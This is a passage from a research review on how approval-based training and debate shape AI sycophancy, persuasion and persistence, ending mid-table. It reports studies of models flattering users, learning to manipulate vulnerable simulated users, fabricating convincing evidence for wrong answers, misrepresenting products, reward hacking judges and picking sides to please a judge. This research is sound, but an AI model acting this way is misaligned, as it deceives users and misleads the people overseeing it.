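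Crowdworkers and Arena voters both favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. When a user made a false claim but seemed willing to hear criticism, Arena voters preferred the less agreeable reply, but crowdworkers did not. The Arena result suggests that people who rate their own conversations can reward correction when they are open to it.

Raters also disliked replies that contradicted a user who was right. In all three collections the preferred reply was less likely than the alternative to do this, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 among the crowdworkers and 0.7 in Community Alignment. The Arena gap was about twice the 2.0-point preference there for replies that wrongly agreed. A model that can't tell which users are right could learn from such ratings that contradicting people is risky, even if no rater wanted flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly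 warn that when a collection is full of valid claims, raters might reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a broader link between agreement and reward.

The small differences need some caution because the automated grader's error rate is larger than a two-point gap. It matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples and expert labels on 93% of another 99. The preference for agreement had the same direction with two other graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no separate figures for users who objected to the model's previous answer, which is the case the claim is about.

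### Taking the user's side through the instructions

Outside raters can pick up a user's preferences from the instructions they follow. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, the scoring guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position", although the team's request for the guides didn't mention sycophancy.

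Models trained on guides that favoured the values wrongly agreed more often than models trained on the opposite guides, and the gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The final gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. But a model trained with a neutral judge still wrongly agreed in 37.89% of cases, only two points below the average for the guides that favoured the values. The wording of the guides therefore explains a small part of the model's agreement, though its effect showed no sign of levelling off.

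Telling a judge to avoid sycophancy may not be enough either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge compared replies using guidance from Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to the judge's preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy directly in the reward made its ratings of a text depend less on whether the user had said she liked it. This test concerned feedback on texts, not disputes over facts, but the bias came from a judge that was not part of the conversation.

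### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday the company had realized something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, on May 2, was more detailed and less certain. It listed several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and said each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have been enough to make the model sycophantic.

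In its second explanation, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that the additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had likely amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It also said the clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its first explanation, OpenAI had described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it isn't clear how much of the signal was new.

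This is probably the best real-world evidence that users' own ratings reward a model for pleasing them. It is a weak test, though, because neither explanation compares the update with a version that left out only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also didn't say who or what supplies the primary signal, so we can't tell whether outside raters were the ones restraining the model.

Users' approval influenced the launch as well as the training. Users in a small pre-release test seemed to like the model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Its pre-deployment checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support the testers' unease.

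### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tried something similar the year before, training models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. They prompted a language model to put itself in the user's place and rate each reply on a ten-point scale. The rating was therefore designed to represent the view of the user in the conversation, although no real person gave it.

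The share of harmful conversations rose sharply after training. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation and deception, the models learned to pick out those users and use these tactics on them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Williams and colleagues contrast these results with earlier studies of training on human feedback, which had found only relatively mild sycophancy.

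The experiment shows what optimising for users' approval can produce when some users are easy to exploit. It can't show how often real users would reward the same behaviour, because both the users and the ratings came from language models. It also doesn't show how much worse users are as raters than outsiders. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to veto problematic conversations during training, but this sometimes led to manipulation that was harder to detect.

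### Conceding or reassuring?

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, the speaker illustrated what these models learned by quoting one model's plan for a reply to a user. The model would describe a habit as a necessary evil, suggest that quitting was a bad idea, and leave out the negative consequences. It was choosing what to tell the user so that he would feel good about the reply, rather than giving up a disputed answer.

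OpenAI described GPT‑4o similarly, saying that it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Neither of the company's explanations mentions the model abandoning correct answers when challenged, although a model that inclined to please users may well have done that too.

A user who questions an answer because she wants reassurance may reward the model for repeating it. Suppose she asks an assistant whether it has saved her file, and it says yes without checking, though the file wasn't saved. She writes "Are you sure?", hoping to hear yes again. Repeating the false answer is most likely to please her, and it will earn a good rating if she rates the reply before opening the file. Another user might type the same words because he dislikes the answer, and he would be happier if the model changed it.

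When the challenger is also the rater, training may reward whichever answer the challenger wants to be true. That often means giving way, since people who object to an answer usually want a different one. But a model trained on users' approval could also become very firm about comforting falsehoods. A test that only counts changed answers would score that firmness as good behaviour. This fits Williams and colleagues' warning that standard sycophancy evaluations may miss the effects of such training.

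## What does training reward when a judge hears only the model?

Suppose a rater must decide whether an answer is right and hears only the model's case for it. She can reward answers that look correct to her, and the less time she has to check them, the more of those answers will be wrong. She has no position of her own, so she can't reward the model for agreeing with her.

### An experiment with evaluators short of time

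Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the second, it solved programming problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test, on average 34 per problem.

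The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Together they judged 250 questions from each task without knowing whether the output came from before or after reinforcement learning. A correct verdict on a passage question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

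The human evaluators measured only the result of training, while the reward during training came from three substitutes for them. For the passage questions, one reward model imitated human judges' verdicts from an earlier study of debate, and another was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

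| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier judges' verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval went to answers that were no better than before. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't affect the results. When the rewards were based on earlier judges' verdicts, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

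Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. The evaluators didn't try less hard on that output either, since they used the full three minutes both times on the passage questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

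Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to see what had fooled them. The model also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked out real lines from the passage that seemed to support its answer, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

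Before training, the model sometimes began by defending option A and ended up arguing for option B, and evaluators noticed. The trained model stuck to one answer.

In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

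As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test, and had evaluators judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and accepted errors increased much less. On the passage questions, the smaller increase in accepted errors was partly because the arguments, which the reward did not depend on, had become less convincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure".

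### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code and found problems that affect how to interpret these results. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users described earlier.

The reward model for the passage questions received the question, the two options and the argument it was scoring, but not the story, so it couldn't distinguish true claims about the story from invented ones. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that they didn't in 86–88% of cases. In their own run of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

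In most cases, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could only improve how the argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues call these limits major bugs. Wen and colleagues replied that they were part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. This is true of many raters, but the reward model imitated the verdicts of judges in the earlier debate study, who had help that it lacked, including a tool that verified quotations.

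Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. They used the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't test whether the newer model or the reasoning step prevented the fall.

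The re-analysis has its own gaps, since it didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two set-ups. The fault was milder in programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the reward still ran real tests. The control is also a little puzzling because correctness on the passage questions rose there, presumably with the same shortened stories.

The original finding probably holds in a narrower form, that training on a judge who can't check the facts can make wrong answers more convincing to people. The replication suggests that a judge who has the facts can reward accuracy, even when nobody argues the other side. So what the rater can see matters, as well as whether she took part in the dispute. Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they point out that where this has happened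 in deployed products, the cause was users' own feedback, which they consider importantly different from paid annotators' ratings.

### Winning over an audience

A judge who can't see the facts is unrealistic in some settings but normal in others, such as advertising, where a shopper usually has only the advert. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each read two competing messages, neither of which responded to the other, and chose one without seeing the source material.

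El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience members had thought of each message. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages against the source texts and flag false or harmful messages.

Approval mostly rose after training. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they said only which pitch made them more likely to buy, so their choices don't show whether they would have noticed a false claim. The trained model once described a watch case as silicone, though nothing in the product description supported this.

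Misrepresentation in sales also rose, from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to 2.41% with ordinary training and 2.60% with text feedback. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27% respectively, even though its pitches hardly became more popular. These increases are only one to five pitches in a thousand, and the untrained Qwen's rate varied by about 0.2 points between repeated checks. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from ordinary training and the rise from text feedback.

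Results elsewhere were mixed. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points from a base of 5–6%. In social media posts, it nearly tripled for Qwen after text feedback, to 4.79%, but fell for Llama from 7.78% to 5.53%, although both models became more popular. With a different simulated audience, described only by traits such as age, income and education, approval rose again. Misrepresentation in sales also rose with this audience, by a relative 18% on average, but campaign disinformation didn't change on average.

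El and Zou's results suggest that a model trained to please an audience that cannot check its claims will often become more popular and sometimes less truthful. This is weaker than their conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". They note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

### Do raters prefer assertive replies?

People may dislike hedging more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how models express doubt, found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added words of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Annotators also disfavored hedged replies, and words of certainty were slightly more common in the replies they rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%).

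More recent reward models share this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test that changed only whether the reply sounded unsure, not the question or the answer. Every reward model in the test preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Preferring unhedged errors is particularly harmful because doubt is most useful when the answer is wrong. Correcting the part of the reward model's internal signals that tracks hedging reduced the bias and made the model more favourable to hedged replies, especially where it was itself unsure.

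Models that grade replies directly also tend to penalize expressed doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most judging models gave lower scores to answers that stated how confident they were, especially when they expressed doubt. In simulated job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models gave confident answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610.

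Time pressure might make this worse for human judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that hurried annotators may rely on superficial features, and recommends giving them an "unsure" option and watching for suspiciously fast ratings. It does not measure how much confidence sways a hurried rater.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judging models both favour vague statements more than people do. Vagueness differs from hedging, since "several factors played a role" is vague but confident. The paper also found that judging models preferred sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a judge outside the conversation isn't necessarily less inclined to side with the user.

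Hedging can also raise the reward if the judge checks each claim and penalises errors, because a vague claim is harder to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, adds a penalty to stop this. Each description is allowed a few hedges, depending on its length, and every extra one multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Five extra hedges cut the reward by about 39%.

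### Convincing is not the same as persistent

Wen and colleagues' evaluators gave one verdict on each reply, and El and Zou's audience chose between finished messages. Neither group challenged the model and waited for a response, so these experiments test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, but not whether it makes a model keep an answer that someone disputes.

Training that makes a model more consistent within one reply might also make it more persistent when challenged. Evaluators noticed when the untrained model switched sides in the middle of an argument, and training made it more consistent. A judge reading a dispute might likewise take a change of answer as a sign that the model doesn't know the subject. But the models in these experiments never saw an objection in training, so whether their consistency would survive a challenge is an open question.

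A judge's preference for confident answers doesn't determine whether training rewards persistence or capitulation either. In the dispute about February 1900, "You're right, it had 29 days" is just as assertive as "No, it had 28". A judge who only dislikes hedging would mark down "I think it was 28, but I'm not certain" and rate the other two equally.

Training with such a judge could even make a model concede more often. Suppose the base model concedes 40% of the time, and 75% of its concessions are unhedged, compared with 50% of the replies in which it persists. If unhedged replies score 1 and hedged ones 0, training at β = 1 raises the concession rate to about 45%, even though the score doesn't depend on whether the model concedes.

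Wen and colleagues' set-up could test persistence directly because the right answers are known. Researchers could give the model the same objections before and after training, some defending the right answer and some the wrong one, and compare its regressive and progressive rates. If both fell, the training would have made the model more stubborn.

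## What does training reward when an opponent does the challenging?

Debate adds a participant whom the one-sided experiments lacked, an opponent who disputes the answer in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted many wrong answers partly because nobody showed them what was wrong. Irving and colleagues reasoned that someone who would never find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

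The opponent should also change what a model learns. As Michael and colleagues present the argument, neither debater can get away with a claim that its opponent can refute to the judge's satisfaction, so training models to win should teach them not to make such claims. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If tricking or tiring out the judge is easier, training will reward that instead.

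The debater with the wrong answer still has no reason to admit it, because admitting it guarantees defeat, but the proposal only requires that debater to lose.

### Debate and consultancy compared

The early comparisons of debate with consultancy mostly involved no training. Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted.

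Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debater with the wrong answer therefore won only about one debate in six, but would have won none by conceding.

The scoring penalized surrender especially heavily. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to its answer, so 50% scored −1, 10% about −3.3 and 1% about −6.6. A debater who admitted defeat and so moved the judge from 10% to 1% would lose more points than one who slipped from 50% to 10%. Michael and colleagues penalized the judge slightly for each extra round but did not penalize the debaters, because they didn't want a debater who expected to lose to argue badly just to end the debate sooner.

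In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less as debaters improve. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which should happen more as consultants improve. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and hid the story from the judge. They optimised the debaters for persuasiveness at the time of use, without retraining them. Debate beat consultancy, and its lead grew with the debaters' ability, though the trend was unclear for the strongest models, which were about as capable as GPT-4.

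Part of that lead may be due to a gullible judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half of those consultants were defending wrong answers, as is usual in consultancy, the judge must have accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers. Persisting in a wrong answer usually won the judge's approval because nobody argued against it.

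*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, where the judge usually has the same information as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. This suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from debaters bringing the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see.

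They also tried "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses which answer to defend. In a debate, the opponent must then argue the other side. These versions are closer to ordinary training, where a model defends an answer it came up with itself.

### Learning to win against a copy of itself

Few researchers have trained models on the outcomes of debates. Radhakrishnan tried this in 2023, but the training didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report training that did.

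The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The model then debated copies of itself on the same kind of story questions, again with the story hidden from the judge. Each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, retrained on people's verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

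At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the team played out the debate from both. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end. A modified form of direct preference optimisation then trained the model toward this target:

preference for speech A over speech B = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward, between 0 and 1. If speech A leaves the judge 60% confident and speech B leaves it 50% confident, the target preference for A is about 67%.

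Each debate produced three such pairs, one of opening speeches and one of second speeches for each of the two openings. Training covered both sides of 1,252 questions, so each round added 7,512 pairs. Half of them trained the model to argue better for the wrong answer.

After two rounds, the trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. No step of the debaters' training rewarded accuracy.

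For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in the same way. The judge accepted its answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge was right 68% of the time when one trained consultant argued one side, 72% when it judged a consultant for each answer separately and the results were averaged, and 75% when it read both consultants' cases together. In debates, it was right 77% of the time.

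The last two figures don't fit well with the idea that being challenged keeps a debater honest. The two consultants in the 75% version never saw each other's speeches, so neither could challenge the other, and the judge did almost as well. Debates with only opening speeches were also as informative as full ones, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts. In an example transcript, each copy of the trained model begins its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. One of them was therefore persisting in a wrong answer, and neither conceded.

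An opponent may still matter during training. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much text from the stories, while the consultant quoted less, although that drop was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the passages were repeated from its first. The debater's success also carried over much better than the consultant's to a judge not used in training. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for the debater and 0.51 for the consultant.

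The debater and the consultant both kept their answers throughout, but the debater learned to present evidence, while the consultant learned to repeat itself in ways that worked on one particular judge. This fits the idea that an opponent improves how a model defends its answer more than it reduces how often the model keeps it, though the study covered only a small model and one kind of question.

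### A critic that can also be wrong

In a debate over fixed answers, the reward can't influence which answer a debater starts with. Newer experiments let the model choose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini 2.5 Flash model write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The same model also wrote a critique of each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

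The baseline used the same judge without a critic. Much as expected from the experiments with a lone model, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level with further training. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with a program that checked the answers.

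The two-point difference is modest. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. It is also the clearest sign that an opponent can make training reward right answers. This effect occurs when the model chooses an answer, before anyone has challenged it.

The critic's incentives were less reassuring, because it got more reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that obeyed would usually get almost no reward. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, the judge gave too much weight to length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

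Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, also found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. If a judge is persuaded by these objections, training may punish a model for giving a correct answer, however well the model defends it.

In the basic version, the solution's writer couldn't reply, so the experiment didn't test persistence. A second version added a rebuttal, which earned the same reward as the original solution. Admitting an error would probably lose the writer the judge's votes, so the writer still has an incentive to defend the solution. An extra round did make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the solutions and verdicts, so their results don't show how the writer responded to a correct critique.

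In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and let a critic agree or disagree with it, rather than requiring the critic to object. They did not train any models, but compared the judge's verdicts in this setup with its verdicts when only the proposer argued for its answer.

Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often. Training on such verdicts would reward persisting in a mistake less, without penalizing right answers more.

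In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Rebuttals again had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals matter during training, so this doesn't contradict the benefit that Kenton and colleagues found from an extra round.

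### Debaters who may not concede

The firmness of debaters is weak evidence that a judge's approval teaches persistence, because the rules of the experiments usually determine whether debaters hold firm before training can have any effect.

| Study | Who chooses the answer | Can a debater give it up? | Does the verdict train the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | the researchers | only at a heavy cost in points | no |
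| Arnesen and colleagues | the researchers | no, since training compares speeches for the same side | yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | the proposer | not during the debate | no |
| Kenton and colleagues | the solution's writer | a rebuttal, if there is one, shares the solution's reward | yes |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | the researchers | no, the prompt forbids it | no |

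The last study gives the most explicit instructions. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, receives the instruction "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement", and so do consultants. Debaters must also argue from a general belief that matches their statement, even if it conflicts with what they know. The researchers added that requirement because the models have been fine-tuned to be truthful and "might otherwise converge toward a shared position". So they thought some debaters might drift toward agreement without it, whereas naturally stubborn models would hold their positions in front of a judge.

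Assigned sides also limit what training could teach. If the instructions already make concessions very rare, the reward has almost none to encourage or discourage, as in Shapira and colleagues' theorem. Arnesen and colleagues' model had learned from debate transcripts to defend its side before the judge's confidence began to shape its speeches. Their result shows that training can improve the defence, but not that it made the model less willing to concede.

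Instructions don't always outweigh rewards, however. In one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy even though the prompts had steered the model toward misaligned behaviour. A rule against conceding might likewise weaken if training rewarded concessions. To separate the effects of instructions from those of rewards, researchers could let debaters change their answers and count how often they do so before and after training.

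### When judges may change their minds

The October 2026 study is still useful for its findings about judges. It tested 507 human participants across five conditions, on 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

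Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but it made people more confident. The claim about judges would predict this pattern for a lone advocate who may not back down. However, the groups were small, and people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

Results were mixed for judging models. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Training on verdicts like Gemma's would reward persisting in a wrong answer about as much as persisting in a right one.

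In some tests, judging models also discussed the debate with one another and could change their answers. The researchers had given each judge a true or false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in its view after the debate changed its answer during the discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

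The lone judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with a false belief adopted it in only 17.7%, so being wrong was not the main reason they gave way. Panels that mixed models from several companies did better. On mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and adopted them 27.8% of the time.

Many judges gave in to a majority of their peers, even though no user was involved and no rating depended on the outcome. The judges were instructed to engage constructively with one another, which may explain some of this. Still, the result fits poorly with a simple rule that models yield to users and hold firm against everyone else. The debaters in the same study never yielded, but they had instructions not to.

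### Growing more confident against opposition

Part of the claim about judges is that models learn to sound sure of themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tracked how confident models said they were as a debate went on. Ten models argued assigned sides of six policy motions over three rounds, and after each speech the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

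Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances should average 50%. The experiment had four versions, each with 60 debates. The models' opening bets averaged well above 50% in three versions and matched it only in the fourth, where the models were told that the odds were even. The bets then rose in all four versions.

| Opponent and information | Average bet after opening speeches | Average bet after closing speeches | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
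|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy of itself, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy of itself, with both bets public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

In the first row, both sides were equally confident, so the result is hard to explain as strong models correctly expecting to beat weaker ones. Debates between identical copies rule out that explanation. Telling the models that the odds were even brought the average opening bet down to exactly 50%, though individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. Hearing the other side's case still raised the average bet. Showing each side the other's bets hardly changed anything, so an opponent's confidence didn't make the models more cautious.

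Part of the rise may come from when the models placed their bets. Each model bet after its own speech and before the opponent answered, so it was judging its latest argument unopposed. But it had read the opponent's earlier speeches, and the bets still rose.

A debater's bet that it will win also doesn't show that it believes its answer. It might expect to win with a weak case if its opponent argued badly, and these motions had no agreed right answer to check against. Prasad and Nguyen didn't train the models on the debates, so the overconfidence may have come from general training on human approval, or just from the instruction to argue one side. In an earlier study they cite, college debaters gave similar estimates, averaging 65%, so people arguing to win aren't necessarily better calibrated.

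These results therefore support half of the claim about judges, that models can become more confident when challenged, but they don't show that a judge's reward is the cause.

### Choosing the judge's side

Models behave quite differently if they know something about the judge and can choose their side beforehand. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 questions with no settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their own views, and for each model kept only the questions it answered consistently when they were reworded.

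They then told the model that it would have to convince a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and asked which side it wanted to defend. If the model had put duty above retribution, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. For comparison, they also asked the model to choose a side without describing the judge.

The models often dropped their own view for one that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Carro and colleagues show the rates for each model only in a chart. The text gives a significance level (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy), which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure the size of the shift. Having an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would face the judge alone, while the two OpenAI models switched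 more often before a debate.

This looks like the deference people expect models to show users, but directed at a judge. In both cases, the model needs the other party's approval. That doesn't show that approval training taught the models to defer to whoever holds approval, because the prompt explicitly set the goal of convincing the judge, and a competent advocate who was free to choose would take the easier case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge the tension between keeping one's own view and doing the task as set. The models also made their choice before anyone had disputed anything, so it isn't a concession in the sense used here.

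The prompts for the later rounds forbade the models to abandon the stance they had chosen. Someone who saw only the debate would see a model holding firm against its opponent, with no sign that it had already adapted its position to the judge.

All four models won more often when they defended their own prior view than when they switched sides. The description of the judge was also misleading, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, which delivered the verdicts, had instructions to stay objective and never played the character. It still had leanings. Over repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and sides, it chose the same stance about 85% of the time, and in consultancies about 78%.

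If developers used verdicts like these as a reward, much of the reward would depend on which side the model took and less on how well it argued. A model with an assigned side could do little about that, but one that could choose would get more reward by learning which side the judge already favoured and taking it. The rules of the debate would then require it to keep defending that side.

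## Do current models respond differently to users, experts and other challengers?

If approval training has taught models to give way to the people who rate them, they should yield more to a user than to anyone else who raises the same objection. If models instead treat any claim in the prompt as evidence, the quality of the claim should matter more than who makes it. Researchers can test these predictions by changing the challenger while keeping the question and the disputed answer the same.

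### An objection in conversation and in a comparison

Models often abandon right answers when a user objects, yet they do fairly well when developers ask them to judge between conflicting answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied this mismatch in eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models, all since replaced by newer ones. The questions came from five multiple-choice sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. When two models disagreed on a question, Kim and Khashabi used one model's answer and reasoning as the objection to the other's. They chose the pairs so that the tested model's first answer was right about half the time.

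The model saw the objection either as the user's next message or in a new prompt that showed both answers side by side and asked which was correct. The table shows how often the eight models, on average, ended up with the other answer.

| How the model met the other answer | All cases | When its first answer was right | When its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
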